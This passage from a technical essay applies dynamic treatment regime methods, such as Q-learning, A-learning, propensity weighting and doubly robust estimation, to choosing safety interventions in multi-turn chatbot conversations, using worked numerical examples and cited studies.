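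The formula is harder to use when x₂ is a page of text instead of one of two labels. No two histories are alike, so the operator has to estimate the factors with statistical models, and errors in those models cause errors in the value. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe a case in which no treatment has any effect, yet common regression models will certainly indicate one if the sample is large enough. *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses more flexible models to estimate the formula over many time points.

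### Stages and histories

Most conversations with chatbots are short. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several collections of conversations, counting a message and its answer as one turn. Conversations average 1.61 turns in WildChat, which contains over three million chats, and 2.02 in another collection of a million. The median in both is one turn. The 142,808 conversations in ShareChat, which users chose to make public, average 4.62 turns, with a median of 2. People probably share their longer and more interesting conversations, so typical use is likely closer to the lower figures.

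Conversation length matters because later turns count only if they happen. Suppose that in the two-turn example some users leave after the first answer, whichever answer they get, and that a turn that doesn't happen scores 0. Guiding first loses 1 point at turn 1 and gains 1.6 at turn 2, so it is better than refusing first only if more than 62.5% of users continue. With a median conversation length of one turn, at most half continue, so refusing first would be better. But that median covers all kinds of chats, and someone in distress, or someone whose request the model has just refused, may be much more likely to write again.

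Logs can also show the wrong end point for a conversation. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that chat sessions with an assistant for creative work average 2.65 prompts. When users left the chat to export their work, the software recorded the export in a different session, so these successful users looked as if they had given up. In a safety log, a person who leaves a chat to call a crisis line might also look as if they had given up.

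A conversation usually has fewer stages than turns, because a stage is a point at which the selector has a real choice to make, and most turns of most conversations don't require one. A conversation of thirty turns with one suspicious message may have only two or three stages. Claude keeps using the weaker model after a switch, so a single decision replaces what could be many and affects every later turn.

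The history should contain whatever affects both the choice of intervention and the outcome, which is often more than the latest message. In each conversation scripted by Nepal and colleagues, the user changed the subject to medieval history in the last part. A question about the Middle Ages is harmless by itself, but the right reply may be different if the person has just written that they want to die. The chatbots' replies did depend on the earlier messages to some extent. The odds that they would bring up outside help again were ten times as high if the user had expressed an intention to act as when the user had expressed only a passive wish to be dead.

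The history should also include earlier interventions and how the user responded to them. A user who has already met two refusals may react differently to a third. The responses can be hard to interpret, however. In the creative assistant, 44.4% of chat users reworded their requests, mostly because they wanted to change a result they had received and not because the assistant had failed. Rewording after a refusal could be an honest clarification or an attempt to get around the safeguard, and a log that records only "user rephrased" does not distinguish the two.

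An operator can shorten the history if the omitted details would not change the best choice or the expected outcome. OpenAI's safety summaries are an attempt at this. Whatever form the history takes, it must give the selector the same kinds of information as the data used to develop its rules. Schulte and colleagues show that, under this condition, the same rules also apply to a patient who arrives partway through treatment, even if earlier doctors made poor decisions. A selector could therefore take over a conversation partway through, provided that it gets the full record and the data included similar histories.

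### When one turn is enough

Rastogi and colleagues list the usual difficulties of planning ahead: a huge number of possible situations, few long-term results to learn from, and the problem of working out which earlier action caused a given result. *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health* (2023) gives an example from Keheala, a health program that contacts patients. A contextual bandit with 23 contacts a day achieved about the same rate of patient verification as the program's existing policy with 26. The paper notes that the bandit is shortsighted by design, but that an algorithm for learning long-term effects would need substantially more data. With few records, a good estimate of the immediate effect may lead to better decisions than a poor estimate of the total effect.

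One compromise is to keep the contextual bandit and change its reward. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) notes that a bandit with a carefully designed reward can approximate full reinforcement learning. In the two-turn example, subtracting 4 points at turn 1 for each ambiguous message that follows is enough. Refusing then scores 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 on average and guiding scores 7 − 0.2 × 4 = 6.2, so a selector that maximizes only the current turn's reward correctly chooses to guide. Setting the penalty is hard, however, because the 4 points came from solving turn 2 first.

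Another compromise is to look a few turns ahead, as Wu and colleagues did. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the change after one turn is easy to attribute to one response but can miss delayed effects, while the result of a long conversation also reflects everything the system did after that response. The paper uses a limited number of simulated turns and restarts the simulated user from the same mental state each time, which is impossible with a real person. For a system that asks clarifying questions, *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) adds a look-ahead value to the immediate reward for the information a question brings out.

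Rastogi and colleagues avoid the sequential problem by making one choice per conversation. Their system picks a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for each type of user, keeps it for all five turns, and learns from the final verdict. This is again a contextual bandit, with each conversation as one round. The system cannot respond to anything that happens during the conversation, but that would hardly matter in the two-turn example, where always guiding scores 15.0 out of a possible 15.2.

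Considering only the current turn is safe when the conversation is about to end, or when one intervention is so much better now that nothing later could make up the difference. It is also safe when the choice of intervention has little effect on the kinds of messages users send next and no effect on how well later interventions work. That may be true for a question about the dose of a common medicine, but it is much less likely for a person in distress, because the reply may strongly affect what they say next or whether they write again at all.

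## How does Q-learning estimate a treatment regime?

When the choice at one turn affects the next, an operator needs a rule for each turn and usually has to find these rules using only records of past conversations. Backward induction gives the best rules if the operator knows the average score of every intervention after every history. Q-learning (the Q stands for "quality") estimates those averages with regression, which uses the records to fit a formula that predicts one quantity from others.

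### Two regressions, run backward

Suppose a judge gives the first answer a score of Y₁ and the second a score of Y₂, and the operator wants the highest total. There is one Q-function per turn:

Q₂(h₂, a₂) = E[Y₂ | H₂ = h₂, A₂ = a₂]

Q₁(h₁, a₁) = E[Y₁ + max over a₂ of Q₂(H₂, a₂) | H₁ = h₁, A₁ = a₁]

Q₂ is the expected score of an intervention at the last turn. Q₁ is the expected total if the selector applies a₁ now and makes the best choice at turn 2. Laber, Lizotte and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic treatment regimes*, give a version of the algorithm that estimates both from records:

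1. Regress Y₂ on the history H₂ and the intervention A₂. This gives an estimate of Q₂.
2. For every recorded conversation, use that estimate to predict the score of each intervention available at turn 2. Take the highest prediction and add Y₁. The result, Ỹ, is called a pseudo-outcome.
3. Regress Ỹ on H₁ and A₁. This gives an estimate of Q₁.
4. Read off the rules. At each turn, the selector picks the intervention with the highest estimated Q for the history.

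Q-learning uses the pseudo-outcome because the old selector may have chosen badly at turn 2. Regressing the actual total on the first intervention would count that mistake against the first intervention, even though a better selector would not repeat it. A conversation that ended after one turn is left out of step 1, and its pseudo-outcome is Y₁.

### What goes into the regressions

With two interventions, coded 0 and 1, any Q-function splits into two parts:

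Q(h, a) = m(h) + a · C(h)

The treatment-free part, m, is the expected score under intervention 0. The contrast, C, is the change in expected score from using intervention 1 instead. The rule chooses intervention 1 whenever C(h) is positive, so m does not affect the choice. In the simplest models, both parts are weighted sums of features of the history, and least squares finds the weights.

For a conversation, the features might be an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

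| Feature | At turn 1 | At turn 2 | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt embedding | First message | Latest message | Mostly m |
| Risk score | First message | Conversation so far | m and C |
| Earlier intervention | None yet | A₁ | m and C |
| Judged response | None yet | Score of the first answer | m and C |

Let 0 be a refusal and 1 a guided answer, and suppose that the regression for turn 2 produces this contrast (the numbers are invented):

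C₂ = 2 − 5 × (risk score) + 1 × (1 if the selector refused the first message, otherwise 0)

The rule is then to guide the second answer if the risk score is below 0.4, or below 0.6 after an earlier refusal. Suppose a conversation has a risk score of 0.5 and the old selector refused twice, scoring 8 and then 3. If m₂ predicts 4 for the second refusal, it predicts 4.5 for a guided answer. The pseudo-outcome is therefore 8 + 4.5 = 12.5, although the conversation scored 11.

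Five interventions require four contrasts, one for each alternative to passing the message through. If an embedding has 1,000 numbers and every contrast uses all of them, more than 4,000 weights affect the decision at each turn. An operator therefore has to select features, and those that best predict the outcome may be the wrong ones. Laber and colleagues point out that a feature is useful for decisions only if the effect of the treatment varies strongly with it. For example, a disguise that works on both the normal model and the stricter one predicts harm very well but doesn't help choose between them.

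Laber and colleagues give the example of a trial of treatments for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which recorded more than 360 measurements per child. The analysis used three features at the first stage and added two at the second, such as whether the child had kept to the initial treatment. They say that researchers choose such features by clinical judgment, exploration of the data and convenience, and that finding good features for several stages systematically is still essentially an open problem. Finding good features is considerably harder when the input is a page of text.

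### Learning from records and learning by acting

In computer science, Q-learning usually means a program that learns by trial and error. The program tries an action, observes the reward and the new situation, adjusts its estimate of Q slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Like a contextual bandit, it sometimes has to try actions that don't look best. The statisticians' version runs one regression per stage on a fixed batch of records, without trying any actions.

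SafeCtrl-RL learned by acting, and so did ReGuard, the guardrail for AI agents that comes closest to a treatment regime. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) present it in *From Refusal to Recovery*, where they argue that safety is a sequential problem for agents and that refusing can itself be dangerous. If a car is heading for an obstacle, for example, an agent that refuses to steer causes the crash. ReGuard is a one-billion-parameter Llama model that checks each action an agent proposes and substitutes another if it predicts trouble.

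ReGuard's Q-function does not add up scores. The researchers define a margin ℓ, the distance from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. Q estimates the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent takes this action and then acts as safely as it can. A negative value means that failure has become unavoidable. The basic training rule is

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}

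where z is the guardrail's text-based picture of the situation, s′ and z′ are the next state and the next picture, and γ is 0.99. The maximum over the next action does the same job as the pseudo-outcome. But a treatment regime maximizes an average total, in which good turns can make up for a bad one, while ReGuard is trained on the worst moment.

The researchers used double deep Q-learning. One copy of the network picks the best next action, and a second, slowly updated copy estimates that action's value. For the driving task, ReGuard started with 95% random actions and gradually lowered this to 5%. Training took 400,000 iterations and 66 hours on one graphics card.

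In that task, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles, and the program chose its steering from a text description. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a controller with access to the exact positions. The best of five untrained models, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%, though newer models might do much better. ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, classifying as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its recovery would fail.

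In a shopping task, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, and the untrained one-billion-parameter model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show much. In the last task, ReGuard advised another language model playing a driver who followed advice only if it seemed urgent. Safe arrivals rose from 42.9% with the untrained model to 53.3% with ReGuard. ReGuard's prompt included the correct maneuver, so the task tested its ability to persuade the driver rather than its ability to choose the maneuver.

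The most useful result for selectors comes from a second monitor that Pandya and colleagues trained to predict only whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. Pairing it with a skilled recovery policy hardly raised the success rate, because the alarm came too late to recover. Judging one step at a time can still work. A recovery policy trained on single steps, with labels from the controller that had exact positions, reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it was always in control, more often than ReGuard. But producing those labels required solving the sequential problem first.

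A chat operator could not train a selector this way on live users, because choosing 95% of actions at random would be indefensible with people in distress. ReGuard's mistakes happened in a simulator. Learning from a batch of records can also make a safety rule easier to justify. Lizotte, Laber and Murphy note that regression has long-established measures of confidence in what has been learned, while most reinforcement learning algorithms provide none.

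### Modeling only the contrast

Since the rule depends only on C, an operator can try to estimate C without getting m right. This is the idea of advantage learning, or A-learning. It uses the propensity, π(h) = P(A = 1 | H = h), the probability that a conversation with history h received intervention 1. For the last turn, A-learning looks for the weights ψ in the contrast that satisfy

Σ r · (A₂ − π₂(h₂)) · (Y₂ − A₂ · C₂(h₂; ψ) − θ(h₂)) = 0

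where the sum runs over all conversations, r is the list of features in the contrast, and θ is a working guess at the treatment-free part.

Subtracting A₂ · C₂ from the score removes the effect of the intervention and leaves, on average, what the conversation would have scored under intervention 0. Among conversations with the same history, that remainder should not depend on which intervention they got. The correct ψ therefore makes the remainder uncorrelated with A₂ − π₂, the unpredictable part of the assignment. In the simplest case, with two randomized groups of equal size, a constant contrast and θ set to zero, the solution is the difference between the two average scores.

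Schulte and colleagues call the method doubly robust. The estimate approaches the truth as records accumulate if the model for the contrast is correct and either θ or π is also correct. An operator who assigned the interventions at random knows π exactly, so a bad guess at θ makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

A-learning also works backward, with a different pseudo-outcome:

Ỹ = Y₁ + Y₂ + (d₂(h₂) − A₂) · C₂(h₂)

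A-learning starts from the actual total and adds any loss from a wrong choice at turn 2. The conversation that scored 11 lost 0.5 because the selector refused when it should have guided, so its pseudo-outcome is 11.5. Q-learning gave 12.5 because it replaced the actual second score with a prediction. If the old selector made the best choice at turn 2, A-learning leaves the total unchanged. According to Schulte and colleagues, its main drawback is that it becomes more complicated with more than two treatments.

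An operator can also search for the rule directly. It picks a family of simple rules, such as "use the stricter model if the risk score exceeds c₁ at turn 1 or c₂ at turn 2". It estimates the value of each pair of thresholds from the conversations that followed that rule, weighting each conversation to account for how likely it was to follow the rule, and keeps the best pair. The resulting rule will be easy to explain because every rule in the family is simple. But few conversations follow any particular rule at every turn, and the estimated value jumps as the thresholds change, so the best pair is hard to find.

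### When the models are wrong

Q-learning with simple linear models is almost always wrong at the first turn, even if the model for the second turn is perfect. Suppose the contrast at turn 2, C₂, is normally distributed across conversations with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Choosing the better intervention in each conversation then raises the expected outcome by E[max(0, C₂)] compared with always using intervention 0. This gain is 0.01 if μ is −2, 0.40 if μ is 0 and 2.01 if μ is 2, whereas a straight line through the first and last values would give 1.01 at μ = 0. So if the first message or the first intervention shifts μ, the true Q₁ is curved, and a linear regression will misrepresent it.

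Schulte and colleagues tested how much such errors matter, using simulated HIV patients who might get a drug at the start and again at six months. The right rule was to give the drug at the start if a patient's CD4 count was below 250, and at six months if it was below 360. The contrasts were simple and correctly modeled, but the treatment-free parts were too complicated for the linear models to fit well. With 1,000 patients, Q-learning's estimates of the two thresholds averaged about 200 and 320, while A-learning's averaged 249 and 360.

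Q-learning's rules would wrongly leave about 4% of patients untreated at each decision. The average final CD4 count would still be 1,117 under its regime, compared with 1,119.9 under A-learning's and 1,120 under the best possible regime. The difference is small because the patients who get the wrong treatment are mostly close to a threshold, where the choice makes little difference. This should give an operator only limited reassurance, because an average over all conversations can also be high when a selector mishandles one dangerous message in a thousand.

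Wang and Tom ran more methods on a similar simulation. Their direct search used predictions from Q-learning to reduce noise. They also tried a causal tree, which splits patients into groups and compares the treatments within each group. The table shows the average estimated thresholds for 1,000 patients, with standard deviations across repeated simulations, and how often both decisions were correct for new patients.

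| Method | First threshold (true value 250) | Second threshold (true value 360) | Both decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 199 ± 16 | 319 ± 13 | 92.1% |
| A-learning | 249 ± 9 | 359 ± 9 | 98.4% |
| Direct search | 240 ± 61 | 362 ± 20 | 94.0% |
| Causal tree | – | – | 94.5% |

Q-learning is wrong by about the same amount in each simulation, while direct search is roughly right on average but varies a lot between simulations. A larger sample would help direct search but not Q-learning.

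Q-learning can do better than A-learning when its models are correct. In a simpler simulation by Schulte and colleagues, with one decision, 200 patients and correct models, Q-learning's rule achieved 97% of the best possible value and A-learning's achieved 95%. When the treatment-free part was badly wrong, Q-learning's rule did about 10% worse than A-learning's. Barrett, Henderson and Rosthøj (2013), in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, found the same trade-off between two related methods. The one that modeled outcomes more fully was more efficient when its models were correct, and the one related to A-learning was more robust when they were not.

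All the simulations by Schulte and colleagues described here gave A-learning a correct model of the contrast. Wang and Tom also tested a harder problem with three decisions. At the first two, the correct rule was to treat a patient if either of two measurements was too high, which a linear contrast cannot represent. With 1,000 patients, the causal tree made all three decisions correctly 75% of the time, compared with 71% for A-learning and 66% for Q-learning. With 500 patients, the tree's lead over A-learning was less than two percentage points. Direct search had to set at least six numbers at once, and its results were too unreliable to compare.

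Real data add further complications, as Schulte and colleagues found when they analyzed STAR\*D, a large trial of depression treatments. They asked whether patients who had not recovered should switch to a new treatment or add one to their current one. The data covered 795 patients at the first decision and 330 at the second. Patients who improved enough after the first decision left the trial, much as a conversation can end after one turn, and their score at that point was their outcome.

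At the second decision, both methods recommended that everyone switch, so the estimated rule was a fixed intervention. At the first, the rule depended on how fast symptoms had been changing. Q-learning recommended switching unless the slope of the depression score was below −1.09, and A-learning unless it was below −1.66. For a patient with a slope of −1.3, A-learning would therefore recommend switching and Q-learning would not. The data do not show which recommendation is better, because A-learning's 95% confidence interval for the influence of the slope ran from −0.83 to 1.72, which includes zero.

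Patients in STAR\*D chose whether to switch treatments or add one, and the trial randomized only which drug or therapy they got within that choice. The analysis also left out patients who dropped out between the two stages.

### When two interventions are nearly equal

Correct models do not remove every problem. Suppose two interventions both have a true effect of zero, and a study estimates each one independently with a standard error of 1. The estimates average zero, but the larger of the two does not. For any two numbers,

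max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2

The first term averages zero. In the second, the difference x − y has a standard deviation of √2, so its absolute value averages 2/√π, and the term averages half of that, 1/√π, or about 0.56. With five equally good interventions, the highest estimate averages 1.16.

Q-learning takes such a maximum every time it calculates a pseudo-outcome. If one intervention is clearly better, the maximum almost always picks that one, and the errors cancel out over many studies. When two are nearly equal, the maximum is subject to the winner's curse, as oracle gaps are. Statisticians call this problem non-regularity, because the estimate's behavior changes abruptly as the true difference approaches zero. *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2017) says the problem leads to biased estimates and overconfident conclusions.

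The bias can change which intervention looks best at the first turn. Suppose refusing and guiding are equally good first choices. After a refusal, the two options at turn 2 are equally good, but after a guided answer, one is clearly better. If each option after a refusal is estimated from 50 conversations whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of each estimate is 0.14. The pseudo-outcomes after a refusal are then too high by an average of 0.56 × 0.14, or 0.08, while those after a guided answer are about right. Refusing first looks better only because the estimates that follow it are noisier and closer together. The bias is therefore worst for sequences of interventions that the old selector seldom used.

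More data reduce the bias but do not correct the confidence intervals, because the bias shrinks at the same rate as the standard error and so remains the same fraction of the interval's width. When five interventions have the same true value, an ordinary 95% interval around the highest estimate contains that value only 0.975⁵ of the time, or about 88%, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too high. With two interventions, coverage is still 95%, but almost every miss is again an overestimate.

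At the first turn, ordinary regression software also treats the pseudo-outcomes as observed data and ignores the errors made at turn 2. The usual solution is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the records with replacement, repeats the whole analysis, and measures how much the answer varies over many such samples. Chakraborty, Laber and Zhao (2013), in *Inference for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, explain that the bootstrap fails here because of the non-smooth steps in Q-learning. Even when two interventions are equally good, their estimates almost always differ by chance, and every new sample reproduces that difference as if it were real.

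Their remedy is to draw samples of only m records from the original n. Smaller samples are noisier, so the accidental difference matters less and the two interventions look equal again. Simoneau, documenting software for this method, gives the sample size as

m = n^((1 + α(1 − p)) / (1 + α))

where p is the estimated degree of non-regularity, roughly the share of histories for which the options at the second stage are about equally good, and α is a tuning number. If p is 0, m equals n and the method is the ordinary bootstrap. With 10,000 conversations and α at 0.25, m falls to about 4,800 if p is 0.4 and to about 1,600 if p is 1. The software handles only two stages and may be unstable when many data are missing.

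Another approach corrects the pseudo-outcome. Laber and colleagues examine a method that shrinks the estimated gain from the better intervention and sets it to zero if it is too small relative to its standard error. With the recommended cutoff of about 1.7 standard errors, this reduces the bias about 13-fold when the interventions are exactly equal, but it also removes small gains that are real. They show that the worst-case bias grows without limit as shrinkage increases, and that one cannot tell from the data whether a small estimated gain is real. In their simulations, the pattern of bias was essentially the same with 100 patients as with 10 once they rescaled the differences to match the precision of the larger study.

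They therefore prefer to leave the estimate unchanged and widen the interval where needed. The simplest such method, which they credit to Robins, starts with a confidence region for the contrast at turn 2. For each value in that region, the analyst calculates an ordinary confidence interval for the first turn, treating that value as true, and then takes the union of these intervals. If the region and each interval have 97.5% confidence, the union has at least 95% confidence in large samples, though it can be much wider than necessary.

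The adaptive confidence interval of Laber and colleagues reduces this waste. A preliminary test identifies the histories for which no intervention is clearly better at turn 2. The analyst uses worst-case bounds only for those histories and bootstraps the bounds, which vary smoothly enough for the bootstrap to work. An operator may care more about how likely a repeat of the study would be to pick the same intervention. Lizotte and colleagues estimate this with a voting procedure based on the bootstrap.

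Safety interventions will often be nearly equal. OpenAI's results with its safety notes suggest that, for most traffic, passing a message through and adding an instruction may score about the same. Either choice is then fine at that turn, but the operator can no longer trust an ordinary confidence interval for the comparison at the previous turn. Removing interventions that barely differ from others would reduce the problem with no real loss.

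### A method for text

For conversations, A-learning with a small contrast and a flexible treatment-free part looks like the best choice. Predicting a conversation's score from its text is difficult, and a large neural network using embeddings can do it better than a linear formula. The contrast can remain a short sum over features such as the risk score, the subject and earlier refusals. Schulte and colleagues see this division as a strength of A-learning, since outcomes may depend on the history in complicated ways even when the best rule is simple.

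The case is stronger when the operator controls assignment. An operator that randomizes among acceptable interventions can record the exact propensities, so errors in the network's predictions do not bias the contrast. If the operator instead had to estimate the propensities from text with machine learning, confidence intervals would also be a problem. *Using Machine Learning to Improve Control for Confounding* explains that the ordinary bootstrap is not expected to work in that setting, partly because copies of one record can end up on both sides of a data split that should keep them apart.

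Sample size supports the same conclusion. Q-learning's advantage is precision, which matters most with a few hundred patients. A large chat service can collect far more conversations than that, and extra records reduce random error but not the bias from a wrong model. Q-learning is still worth running first because its regressions are familiar and easy to check. Schulte and colleagues show that the two methods give identical estimates with constant propensities and certain linear models. Direct search suits an operator that only wants to set one or two risk thresholds.

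If the outcome at the last turn is a judge's score of the answer, the operator can also rerun the stored histories under every intervention, which would make the contrast at turn 2 far more precise. With 100 times as many independent histories, its standard error and the upward bias passed back to turn 1 would both be a tenth as large. Using some runs to choose the intervention and the rest to score it, as Cakiroglu and colleagues did, would remove that bias. Only the estimate for the first turn would then depend on how real users had reacted.

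The contrast is the weak point because it depends only on the chosen features. If refusing helps on one topic and backfires on another, and topic is not among those features, neither randomization nor a better network will reveal the difference. A causal tree fitted to the same data could identify groups of messages for which the simple contrast is wrong. It needs many conversations in each group, so it would be least reliable for rare and dangerous requests.

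## What can be learned from the logs of an existing selector?

An operator who wants a better selector usually already has one running and a large log of messages, interventions and judged responses. Q-learning and the other methods in the previous section start from this log. But the old selector did not choose its interventions at random, so comparing their results directly can rank them in the wrong order.

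### A misleading comparison

Suppose that half of all prompts are hard, meaning that the model often answers them unsafely, and half are easy. The old selector applies a strict intervention to 90% of hard prompts and 10% of easy ones, and a light intervention to the rest. On hard prompts, 80% of responses are safe with the strict intervention and 60% with the light one. On easy prompts, the rates are 98% and 96%. (All these numbers are invented.) A log of 1,000 conversations would then look like this on average:

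| Prompts | Intervention | Conversations | Safe responses | Propensity | Safe responses ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Strict | 450 | 360 | 0.9 | 400 |
| Easy | Strict | 50 | 49 | 0.1 | 490 |
| Hard | Light | 50 | 30 | 0.1 | 300 |
| Easy | Light | 450 | 432 | 0.9 | 480 |

The strict intervention is better than the light one for both kinds of prompt. Applied to every prompt, it would produce 89% safe responses, compared with 78% for the light one. In the log, however, 409 of 500 responses are safe with the strict intervention (81.8%) and 462 of 500 with the light one (92.4%), so an operator who looked only at these percentages would drop the strict intervention.

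The strict intervention looks bad in the logs because the selector used it on the hard prompts, just as a hospital's strongest drug can look deadly because doctors give it to the sickest patients. Prompt difficulty affects both the choice of intervention and the result, which statisticians call confounding.

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe the same problem for routers. If a router sends harder queries to a larger model, the larger model can appear to perform worse. They argue that routing is a causal question, like the choice of training data or the comparison of two systems, because the developer wants to know what would have happened under a different choice. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, but it sensibly recommends that developers ask whether the effect could be determined from the log, and under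 what assumptions, before deciding how to estimate it.

### Weighting by the propensity

If difficulty is the only thing that matters and the log records it, the operator can compare the interventions separately for hard and easy prompts and average the results. This doesn't work when X is a page of text, because no two pages are alike. Inverse propensity weighting needs only one number per conversation, the probability π(a | X) that the old selector would choose the intervention it chose. The estimate for intervention *a* is

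V̂(a) = (1/n) Σ 1{Aᵢ = a} · Yᵢ / π(a | Xᵢ)

where 1{Aᵢ = a} equals 1 if conversation *i* received *a* and 0 otherwise. Among conversations with the same x, a share π(a | x) received *a*. If the choice was otherwise unrelated to how the conversation would go, then

E[1{A = a} · Y / π(a | X) | X = x] = π(a | x) · E[Y(a) | X = x] / π(a | x) = E[Y(a) | X = x]

and averaging over x gives E[Y(a)]. An easy prompt that had a 10% chance of the strict intervention stands for ten easy prompts. The last column of the table applies these weights. The strict intervention gets (400 + 490)/1,000 = 89% and the light one (300 + 480)/1,000 = 78%, which are the true values.

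To evaluate a new selector d, the operator replaces *a* with d(Xᵢ). A selector that always used the strict intervention on hard prompts and the light one on easy prompts would score (400 + 480)/1,000 = 88%. This estimate uses 900 of the 1,000 conversations and has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The estimate for "always strict" has a larger standard error, 6.7 points, because half of it comes from 50 easy conversations that each count ten times. Logs are therefore much better for judging a small change to the old selector than a radical one.

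Over several turns, the weights multiply. If a new regime makes choices that the old selector made 10% of the time at each of two turns, only one conversation in 100 matches the new regime, and it gets a weight of 100. With five such turns, only one in 100,000 matches. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates each turn of a health coach's conversations separately and does not claim to give an unbiased estimate of long-run value. This is reasonable with 23 sessions, but it leaves out the effect of one turn on the next.

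### Combining weights with predictions

The direct method, which is the alternative to weighting, fits a model m̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome and averages its predictions for the new choices. The doubly robust estimator uses both:

V̂(a) = (1/n) Σ [ m̂(Xᵢ, a) + 1{Aᵢ = a} / π̂(a | Xᵢ) · (Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ, a)) ]

The doubly robust estimator starts with a predicted outcome under *a* for every conversation. It then adds a correction, which is the average prediction error in the conversations that received *a*, weighted using the propensities so that they represent all conversations. The correction averages zero if the predictions are right, whatever the weights, and it removes the bias in the predictions if the propensities are right.

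The table below repeats the calculation for "always strict", whose true value is 89%. The wrong prediction model ignores difficulty and predicts 81.8% for every prompt. The wrong propensities are 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1.

| What the operator has right | Predictions only | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions and propensities | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Propensities | 81.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
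| Predictions | 89.0% | 69.5% | 89.0% |
| Neither | 81.8% | 69.5% | 84.8% |

As records accumulate, the direct method approaches the truth if the outcome model is correct, weighting if the propensities are correct, and the doubly robust estimator if either is. The contrast estimates of A-learning have a similar protection. When both models are wrong, the bias is the average of

(1 − π/π̂) · (m̂ − m)

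over the conversations, where m is the true expected outcome. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, derive this formula. Because the two errors multiply, moderate mistakes in both can leave a small bias, but the method does not always win. A common variant of weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, and would give 85.5% in the last row, slightly closer to the truth.

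The predictions also reduce noise. With correct models, the standard error for "always strict" falls from 6.7 points to 1.4. Dudík and colleagues found the same advantage on nine public classification datasets, in which they hid every result except that of one randomly chosen label. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimates varied less. The direct method, with a linear model, had a much larger bias. But these conditions were ideal for weighting, because the researchers had assigned the labels with known probabilities.

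An operator can also have known probabilities if the selector records them when it chooses. Reconstructing them later is risky. In the health coaching study, the reconstructed probabilities for the coach's choice of tool had a calibration error of 0.157, meaning they differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. In the example above, errors of 10 points moved the weighted estimate from 89% to 69.5%.

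### Interventions the old selector never tried

Weighting requires positivity, and current selectors probably violate it. A rule that sends every message above a risk threshold to a weaker model has a propensity of 1 for choosing that model above the threshold and 0 below it. If the old selector had used the strict intervention on every hard prompt and the light one on every easy prompt, the weighted estimate for "always strict" would be 400/1,000, or 40%, as if the strict intervention had failed on every easy prompt.

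*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the bias equals the missing outcomes, here half of 98%, or 49 points. Even an infinitely long log would have the same bias. Its direction depends on the scale of Y. If Y runs from −1 for the worst harm to 0 for no harm, an untried intervention contributes 0, the best possible score, so an operator who measured only harm could conclude that an intervention they had never used was perfectly safe.

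Predicting the missing outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because a model trained on results of the strict intervention only for hard prompts must extrapolate to easy ones. Without that extrapolation, the log is compatible with any value from 40% to 90% for "always strict" and from 48% to 98% for "always light", so the two can't be ranked from the log alone. Sachdeva and colleagues compare several remedies, such as forbidding untried interventions or filling in predicted outcomes. They found it particularly effective to search only among selectors that seldom use an intervention on inputs where the old selector never did. This restriction is also cautious from a safety standpoint, but it can't reveal that the old selector was wrong about a whole category of messages.

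When a selector uses a strict threshold, its logs still give some information about the effects of interventions near that threshold. Messages just above the threshold are much like those just below, so comparing their results approximates an experiment. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses this idea to build an estimator for deterministic selectors.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. The researchers compared comments within five percentage points on either side of each threshold, accounting for removals that resulted from user reports and other systems. Deletion reduced later rule-breaking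 in threads of up to 20 comments, even by other people. Users whose comments Facebook had deleted also posted less at first. Their posting gradually recovered, but they continued to break the rules less often. Hiding comments had no clear effect.

An operator can compare results for messages just above and just below a threshold to decide whether to move it. If the threshold is well placed, the two interventions work about equally well there, and the comparison gives no information about messages far above it. A safety selector would need results from those messages to learn whether, for example, a cautionary instruction would handle flagged virology questions better than a weaker model.

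A small amount of randomization fixes this. Suppose the selector with the strict threshold picked one of the two interventions at random for 2% of its traffic. In a million conversations, 5,000 easy prompts would get the strict intervention, enough to measure its 98% success rate with a standard error of 0.2 points. But 5,000 hard prompts would get the light one, which would cause about 1,000 additional unsafe responses. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise the same objection to experiments on moderation, and add that malicious users could exploit the randomization to post harmful content. An operator can avoid most of this harm by randomizing only among interventions it would accept for the message, such as a refusal and a stricter model. The log would still have no data on letting dangerous requests through, but the operator does not intend to do that.

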